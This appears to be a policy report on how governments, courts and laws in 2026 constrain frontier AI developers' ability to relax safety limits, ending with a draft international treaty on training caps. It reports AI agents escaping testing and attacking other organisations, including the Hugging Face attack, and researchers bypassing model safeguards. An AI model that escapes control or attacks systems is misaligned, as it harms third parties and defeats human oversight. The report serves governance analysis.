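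The lack of standards and the risk of leaks are both fair reasons to begin with a pilot, but neither explains why Altman promised employee-like access before discovering the difficulties. The risk of leaks supports supervised computers and limits on publication, both of which METR and Redwood accepted in the summer. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which of its staff an assessor may question, because a promise of confidentiality could cover those conversations too.

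Full access would improve the evidence, but it would not give the assessors a say in the decision. Balesni and his colleagues could not veto a training run even when they were employees. Apollo's assessment also takes four months, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, so an evaluator could have finished such a study in time to inform the restart only if OpenAI had agreed to wait.

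The planned second stage of Transluce's work comes closest to OpenAI's release decisions. In early 2027, Transluce is due to receive information on how the results of OpenAI's evaluations affect those decisions. That would let an outsider trace at least some decisions to the evidence behind them, but only after OpenAI had made the decisions.

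## Three US government interventions in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI can relax their own limits without anyone else's consent, but in 2026 US authorities intervened three times over limits on what these companies could do. The Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models in June and allowed it again 18 days later. The Defense Department penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on military use. In November, California asked a court to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models.

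### The export directive of 12 June

American export law can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the United States. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied that law to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Officials were worried about the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic says Fable 5 has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.

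Lutnick's letter forbade Anthropic to give any foreign person access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's own staff in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The letter did not restrict training, and Americans could in theory keep using the models. But Anthropic said it had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

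The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence services in certain countries. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter raised this risk for countries such as China and Russia.

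These powers probably do not reach that far. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions, the department had also said that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it. A rule about hostile intelligence services is also an odd basis for a licence requirement that covers Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

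The department acted after researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, would not confirm this when a House committee questioned him in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models. S&P Global's account of the hearing does not include any findings from the evaluation.

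### How the department lifted the ban

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement. Mythos 5 therefore became available again first, despite its weaker safeguards, which makes sense if the department cared most about who was using the model.

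On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that neither model needed a licence anymore. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the department had revised its evaluation of the risk that the models would reach hostile users. The department also relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of these two. It could bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

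These undertakings mostly concern cooperation. Baran mentions no test the models had to pass and no required level of resistance to jailbreaks. There was no published standard for imposing or lifting the ban, so other developers could not learn from the episode which abilities would get their own models banned. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could fix this by publishing a control that specified the technical features of concern.

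The government's influence continued after the ban ended. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic was still coordinating with officials in early July over who else could have Mythos 5. OpenAI had just limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had similarly invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

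That scheme was voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. The threat gives officials real influence over releases, but there are no published criteria for how they should use it.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but objected to the process, which it thought should be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, likewise objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the directive banning exports, although they review ordinary export licence applications.

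### The Defense Department and military use

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude from Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Both exclusions limited how the customer was allowed to use Claude, so neither was a capability restriction.

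When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. According to Chatham House, no American company had received this label before. The label allowed the Defense Department to keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limits how the government uses its technology.

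Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. The table's information on the rulings comes from NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

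| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocked the first designation for the time being, as probably illegal |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation, though Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Struck down the first designation and blocked it permanently |
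| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published on 13 November. The second designation stands unless the challenge succeeds.

The courts reached different results largely because they applied different statutes. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, and the San Francisco court found that it did not cover Anthropic. The second covers sabotage or unwanted functions introduced by "any person". A majority of the Washington judges held that it requires no hostile intent, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

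The courts also saw the department's motives differently. In March the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, wrote that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The Washington majority found that the second designation followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy.

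The department feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation, and this concern had some substance. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence: Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. A military has good reason not to depend on a supplier's permission during combat. But the department could have bought from another company without also stopping its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

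The September ruling could also affect capability restrictions, because the majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude as a possible source of risk. Safety frameworks often require developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests. On the court's reasoning, a developer that followed its framework might be designated a risk because its model refused something the military wanted. The court did not have to decide such a case. The designation did not force Anthropic to change its models, but it shows that an outside authority, which is usually meant to stop developers from removing safeguards too easily, may press a developer to remove one.

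### What California wants from OpenAI

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests, and ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack.

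According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that this figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework. If a court held that such a failure misled the public, developers would risk penalties for publishing a safeguard and then not applying it. They could still amend their frameworks, and some might respond by promising less.

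Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, which are activities that harm a community or a large number of people. He asks for:

- an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it;
- an end to the alleged nuisance;
- the return of any money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from it;
- a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation.

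The penalties could be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by counting each misleading statement.

The injunction therefore matters more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The news accounts of the complaint do not mention a request to halt training or to require court approval of future runs.

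A court could probably still impose such a condition. The Unfair Competition Law gives judges broad power to issue orders needed to prevent an unlawful practice. A judge might, for instance, forbid OpenAI to train models with strong hacking abilities until an independent expert had approved the test environment. To have that order relaxed, OpenAI would normally need to persuade the court that the facts or the law had changed materially, or that justice required it. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so OpenAI could not relax the restriction without the court's approval.

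California would find it difficult to get such an order. It would have to prove its case, or at least show early on that it was likely to win. The order would also have to fit the harm. Since the alleged harm came from escaped agents, a judge would have firmer grounds for regulating how OpenAI contains its models than for limiting how capable they become. Few judges would want to supervise training runs, so a settlement with a monitor both sides accept seems more likely than regular hearings.

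OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state disputes that last claim and alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

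Other developers have had similar problems. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that Anthropic and Meta have found their systems hacking into places they should not have. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Four campaign groups have also sued five developers under the same state law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Suing only one company may be unfair if the problem is common, but that does not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

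### Speed, expertise and reasons

| | Export directive | Supply-chain designation | California lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The Commerce Secretary | The Defense Secretary, subject to court review | A state judge, subject to appeal |
| **Speed** | Imposed by letter and lifted after 18 days | In force since March; appeals court ruled after almost seven months | Filed four months after the attack; no ruling yet |
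| **Technical expertise** | A government centre that tests AI models | The department's experience of using Claude | Whatever the two sides and their experts present |
| **Stated reasons** | Private letters to Anthropic | The department's case, examined in court rulings | A public complaint, and eventually a judgment |
| **Means of challenge** | Lawsuit; a customer filed one | Lawsuits by Anthropic, with opposite results | OpenAI can defend itself and appeal |

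A court would have been too slow for the June emergency, because the government needed to act within days if a new model really could give attackers a dangerous advantage. The California case shows how little litigation can do in that time. Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, during its autumn pause. The subpoena was a demand for information and could not stop OpenAI from resuming training the next day.

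Lifting a limit is less urgent than imposing one. Waiting another month does some harm but rarely causes a disaster, so there is usually time to publish the evidence and hear objections. The harm from waiting was unusually high in June because the ban was so broad. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was holding up legitimate defensive work. With a narrower ban, a slower and more open review would have done less harm.

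Unlike the Commerce Department, which had specialists who could test a model, judges have to rely on what the parties tell them, and they may be reluctant to question a security official's judgement. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges asked whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two judges later formed the majority in his favour.

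### Is a government neutral?

The case for letting a government decide whether developers may relax limits is that it has authority over the companies and does not depend on selling their products. Voters can also remove its leaders, but not a company's board. These reasons do not show that a government is neutral, however, and the federal government's conduct in 2026 is evidence that it is not.

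The US government wants to use powerful AI as well as regulate it. Within ten days in June, the administration told agencies to drop suppliers that limited government use, then stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's best models. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations while the Defense Department was calling the company a security risk.

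These decisions are easier to explain if the government wanted to keep the strongest models for itself and its chosen partners than if it wanted to make AI safer, in which case they look contradictory. Keeping the strongest models is a normal aim for a state, but it is a poor basis for judging whether a limit is still needed. If a developer asked to relax a limit on a model with exceptional hacking skills, officials who hoped to use the model would have a reason to approve the request regardless of the safety evidence. They might then restrict everyone else's access.

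California has no military use for the models, but it has a financial interest in the companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, this money helped turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. The state sued OpenAI anyway, so a financial interest does not always make a government lenient. An elected attorney general may also gain from suing an unpopular company, which could lead him to be too strict.

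An authority can be useful without being neutral. The governments that controlled West Germany's arms had strong interests of their own, but seven of them voted, and none could approve a change alone. In June, one cabinet secretary both imposed and lifted the limit. Dividing the decision among bodies with different interests would offer more protection than looking for a neutral official.

The courts provided some of that protection when they struck down the first designation of Anthropic. But Steptoe reports that the Washington court read ambiguities in the second statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Courts therefore check the government least in national security cases, where its own interest in a model is likely to be strongest.

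Foreign governments had no say. In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but Lutnick's directive blocked that access a few days later.

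## What the law requires when a developer changes its safety framework

US authorities intervened in 2026 with older laws on exports, military suppliers and unfair business practices. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws that deal with safety frameworks directly. A law of this kind can impose three different duties on a developer that changes its framework:

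- **Disclosure:** the developer must tell a regulator or the public about the change.
- **Audit:** an outsider must check whether the developer does what its framework requires, and report the result.
- **Approval:** the developer must wait for someone else's consent before the change takes effect.

None of these laws requires a developer to get outside approval to relax a limit, which is the only duty that would give anyone outside the company power over that decision. California and New York require disclosure, and Illinois will add an annual audit from 2028. The EU requires developers to report to a regulator, which can act against a model after its release.

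### California's 30 days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), commonly called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, how it protects the weights of unreleased models from insiders and outsiders, and how it updates the framework itself. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to warn anyone beforehand.

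The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the company first judges whether a change is big enough to announce. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it called the change a minor revision, while critics saw it as a substantial weakening.

A company that fails to comply with its own framework can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A company can avoid the penalty by deleting a security requirement from its framework before it stops following it, and then it only has to publish an explanation.

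This gives companies a reason to amend their frameworks openly instead of interpreting them leniently. The attorney general could ask a court to decide a dispute like the one over OpenAI's interpretation of its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, though probably long after the model's release. A company that amends its framework avoids the risk of such a case, and outsiders can at least see the change.

SB 53 also seems to let a company bind itself. If its framework promised a month's public notice before any relaxation, or required an outside body's consent, ignoring that procedure would violate the framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The procedure would have to cover its own repeal, or the company could delete it before relaxing a limit. No developer has to adopt such a clause, but one that wanted to make its promises more credible could do so under current law.

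The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a military contract might override a safeguard in the framework. The law also overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, if those rules were adopted in 2025 or later. A Californian city therefore could not halt a developer's work until a board of residents had examined it, as the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with some DNA research in 1976.

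California is more cautious about changing its own thresholds than it requires companies to be about changing theirs. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer still fit, taking into account the views of academics, industry and others. The department then reports to the Legislature, and the 10^26 threshold stays in place unless the Legislature changes the law.

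### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows the California law. Davis Polk explains that a large developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, republish the framework with a justification.

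The amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also adopted California's revenue threshold. The law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes, so it applies to companies based elsewhere if they offer their models in the state.

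New York's RAISE Act, unlike California's law, creates a state office with power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might be able to decide what counts as a material change. It is less likely to be able to require its own approval for changes, because the act requires only publication.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires a developer to publish any material modification to its safety framework and the justification for it within 30 days, as in California. The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Neither California nor New York requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts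 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the Illinois act's audit requirements. Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts. They assess whether the developer substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The penalties match New York's, according to a summary by the software supplier Carahsoft.

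Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work. In May 2025, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's security had met the old standard before the company changed it, but an auditor with access to the records might have found out. However, the auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, not whether a change to the framework was wise, so a developer could weaken a rule, follow the weaker version and pass.

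In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems, under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency (Senator McNerney's office). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity (CIO Dive).

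An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write standards for these assessments and set procedures for suspending auditors, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The version Newsom signed does not require developers to use the scheme. Its main effect may be to create a supply of qualified auditors, whom a later law could require developers to hire.

### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

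The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show compliance with the Act another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

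A company that has signed the Code must give the Commission's AI Office access to its unredacted framework, and any update to it, within five business days of confirming the text. Before it places a model on the market, it must also submit a Safety and Security Model Report explaining how it identified, analysed and reduced the model's most serious risks (BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). If the company weakens a safeguard, the AI Office should therefore learn of the change within about a week, and the Model Report should show its effect before release. Neither document needs the AI Office's approval.

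Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers report mainly to the public. Regulators can ask technical questions and read confidential material, but when a company shares a report only with an official, outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the official reviewed it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, get access to their models and order recalls. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the usual first step is a legally binding request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. That is far more than any single penalty under the American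 state laws.

The Commission's power to order a recall is the strongest in any of these laws, but it can use that power only once a model is on the market, and by then someone may already have stolen the weights.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and commits each company to four layers of control, summarised in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In the first two, both internal, the company monitors its models and a separate team checks that the monitoring works.

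The third layer is "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

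The company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it drops a safeguard, the auditor has one fewer control to check, and the Accord does not require the auditor or the committee to approve the change. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no agreed method of testing. The board committee is still useful because it gives an auditor someone above the executives to report to, but its members are directors of the company that wants to release the model.

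The signatories said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified them without changing the terms, it would create a compulsory audit much like the one in Illinois.

| Instrument | Duty when the framework changes | Outside audit | Outside approval | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish new text and justification within 30 days | None | None | $1 million per violation |
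| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish new text and justification | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Publish new text and justification within 30 days | Every year from 2028 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code | Give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days | AI Office may evaluate a model itself | None | 3 percent of yearly sales |
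| California SB 813 and AB 1405, from 2027 | None | Voluntary | None | – |
| White House Accord | None | Voluntary, by an auditor who works with the company | None | None |

### A rule dropped two weeks before release

Suppose a developer's framework requires two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights. On 1 March 2028 the company deletes the requirement because it is slowing down the engineers, and on 15 March it releases a new model. The company is large enough to be covered by all three state laws, offers the model in all three states and the EU, and has signed both the Code and the Accord.

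| Date | Whom the developer must tell |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Nobody outside the company |
| By 8 March | The AI Office, through the amended framework |
| Before release on 15 March | The AI Office, through the Model Report |
| By 15 March | The public, through a transparency report on the new model |
| By 31 March | The public, through the amended framework and its justification |
| At the next yearly audit | The auditor, and later the Illinois authorities and the public |

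Californians could therefore learn of the change up to 16 days after the release. The transparency report might not reveal it earlier, because the company must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework, and by then the framework no longer contains the two-person rule. The company can also redact security details from the published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

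New York would also require the developer to publish the amended framework. Anthropic's current policy goes further than the law requires, since Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect.

Some employees could object before the public knew about the change. SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. But deleting the rule is legal, so an employee would need reason to believe that the weaker security itself posed such a danger. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, but they have to share those reports with officers and directors only once a quarter.

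Few people can challenge a framework change in court once the developer has published it. Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, according to Wilson Sonsini. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, although employees can sue over retaliation. The attorney general would have no violation to pursue if the developer published the change on time and told the truth.

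None of the state frameworks gives anyone outside the company the power to stop the release. California's attorney general could ask a judge for an urgent order under the state's nuisance or unfair competition law, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies intact. He would have two weeks to do so, and the company would not have to tell him about the change during that period. The AI Office could ask questions as soon as it received the amended framework, which might be only a week before the release, and the Commission could later order a recall. The federal government could try to use its export powers, as it did in June 2026, but none of these rules requires the developer to tell it about the amendment.

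### Is disclosure enough?

California's legislators argued in SB 53 that transparency advances "accountability, competition, and public trust", and that reporting should be compulsory because voluntary reports were too inconsistent to protect people. On this view, a company will hesitate to make a change it cannot defend in public, because customers may leave, employees may protest and lawmakers may pass stricter rules. A developer can also face a penalty if its written justification includes a materially false or misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

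Disclosure also has practical advantages. Officials do not need to know more than the company about a new model, the company can quickly replace a rule that turns out to be useless, and no official can refuse sensible changes for fear of blame. Anthropic reworded one of its thresholds in April 2026 after people found it unclear, which is some evidence that companies listen to readers.

The opposing argument is that disclosure leaves the decision with the developer. In February 2026 Anthropic announced the end of its pledge to pause and kept the new policy despite strong criticism. Public pressure is also weakest when the harm falls on people who do not buy the product. If criminals stole a model because the developer had dropped the two-person rule, their victims might never have heard of the company and might have no subscription to cancel. Rivals may also treat the announcement as permission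 to drop the same safeguard.

The legislators seem to have seen disclosure as only part of what safety requires. They acknowledged in SB 53 that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care", and the bill's supporters described it as a first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The second argument is stronger for changes made just before a release, because California's deadline falls after the change and criticism can come too late to matter. The NIH gave 30 days' notice before deciding on changes to its DNA rules. Moving California's deadline to before the change would keep most of the advantages of disclosure and give objectors a chance to be heard.

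Requiring outside approval would go further, and it might burden developers less than they fear. In the example, the company could still release its model on 15 March by keeping the two-person rule while it waited for an answer. Refusing a relaxation blocks a release only when the developer cannot meet its existing rule. An outside check is also most useful then, because the company has the most to gain from deciding that the rule was unnecessary.

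### Enforcement so far

By late November 2026 the best-known cases concerned AI agents that had escaped during testing. None was about an amendment to a framework.

The AI Office issued its first binding requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its powers took effect. One set covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October the AI Office opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented the inquiry as the first real test of the rules.

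Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents in which a model escapes during testing (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Some think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even on the official's reading, a developer could relax its limits on training without breaching the Act, as long as the model did not escape and was not released. California's law goes further because it requires a developer's safety framework to cover the risks of internal use.

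The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI but might wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so proceedings would strain relations with the United States. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

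The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies. SB 53 penalises developers that break their published frameworks, but the complaint's title page cites only the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. One likely reason is that the state wants a court order, and SB 53 provides only fines for breaking a framework.

The public will find it hard to see how well the newer law is working. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish its first yearly summary in 2027, without naming the companies.

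## Proposed international bodies that would decide when AI limits end

A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, would cap the size of AI training worldwide and let either the United States or China block any increase in the cap. These limits would go much further than the laws on safety frameworks.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They accept that governments are not ready to sign such an agreement, but they wrote it in treaty language, so readers can work out who could loosen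 the limits and how.

### What the draft would forbid

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

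The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold for California's SB 53. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

A cap on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would reach the ability that once took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the computing that went into R1.

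The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research as well:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its abilities or cut the computing it needs;
- methods of spreading training across many sites, which could evade monitoring;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Controlled activities could continue under monitoring, while nobody could fund, teach or publish Banned ones. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

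### How the limits could change

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if all members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could dismiss. Other countries could join and accept the limits, but would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members.

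The procedure for changing a threshold would be the same in both directions:

1. The Technical Body proposes the change through the Director-General.
2. Either government can veto it, in which case the existing threshold stays.
3. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the threshold immediately. The change lasts 30 days and then lapses unless the Council approves it.

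The text does not restrict the emergency power to tightening limits, though that was presumably its purpose. To justify raising a limit, a Director-General might argue that a country under cyberattack urgently needed a larger defensive model. The old limit would return after 30 days, but a model trained in the meantime would still exist.

The draft also leaves unclear whether a permanent relaxation would take effect if neither government objected. In one article the Technical Body proposes changes, but in another it modifies thresholds. Negotiators would need to resolve this inconsistency.

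Keeping the existing numerical limit when the two governments disagree protects against a hasty relaxation, but works less well when the limit needs tightening. If banned research continued in secret, developers could build more capable models under the same limit every year, which would relax it in practice. A government that benefited could veto a lower limit.

The Technical Body could also exempt runs above 10^24 FLOP for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety tests if the Director-General judged them safe and neither government vetoed the exemption. Officials could loosen the limit a good deal by exempting one project at a time, without changing the threshold.

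Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending the whole agreement open to negotiation. They suggest requiring a research field with a years-long record of solving misalignment problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

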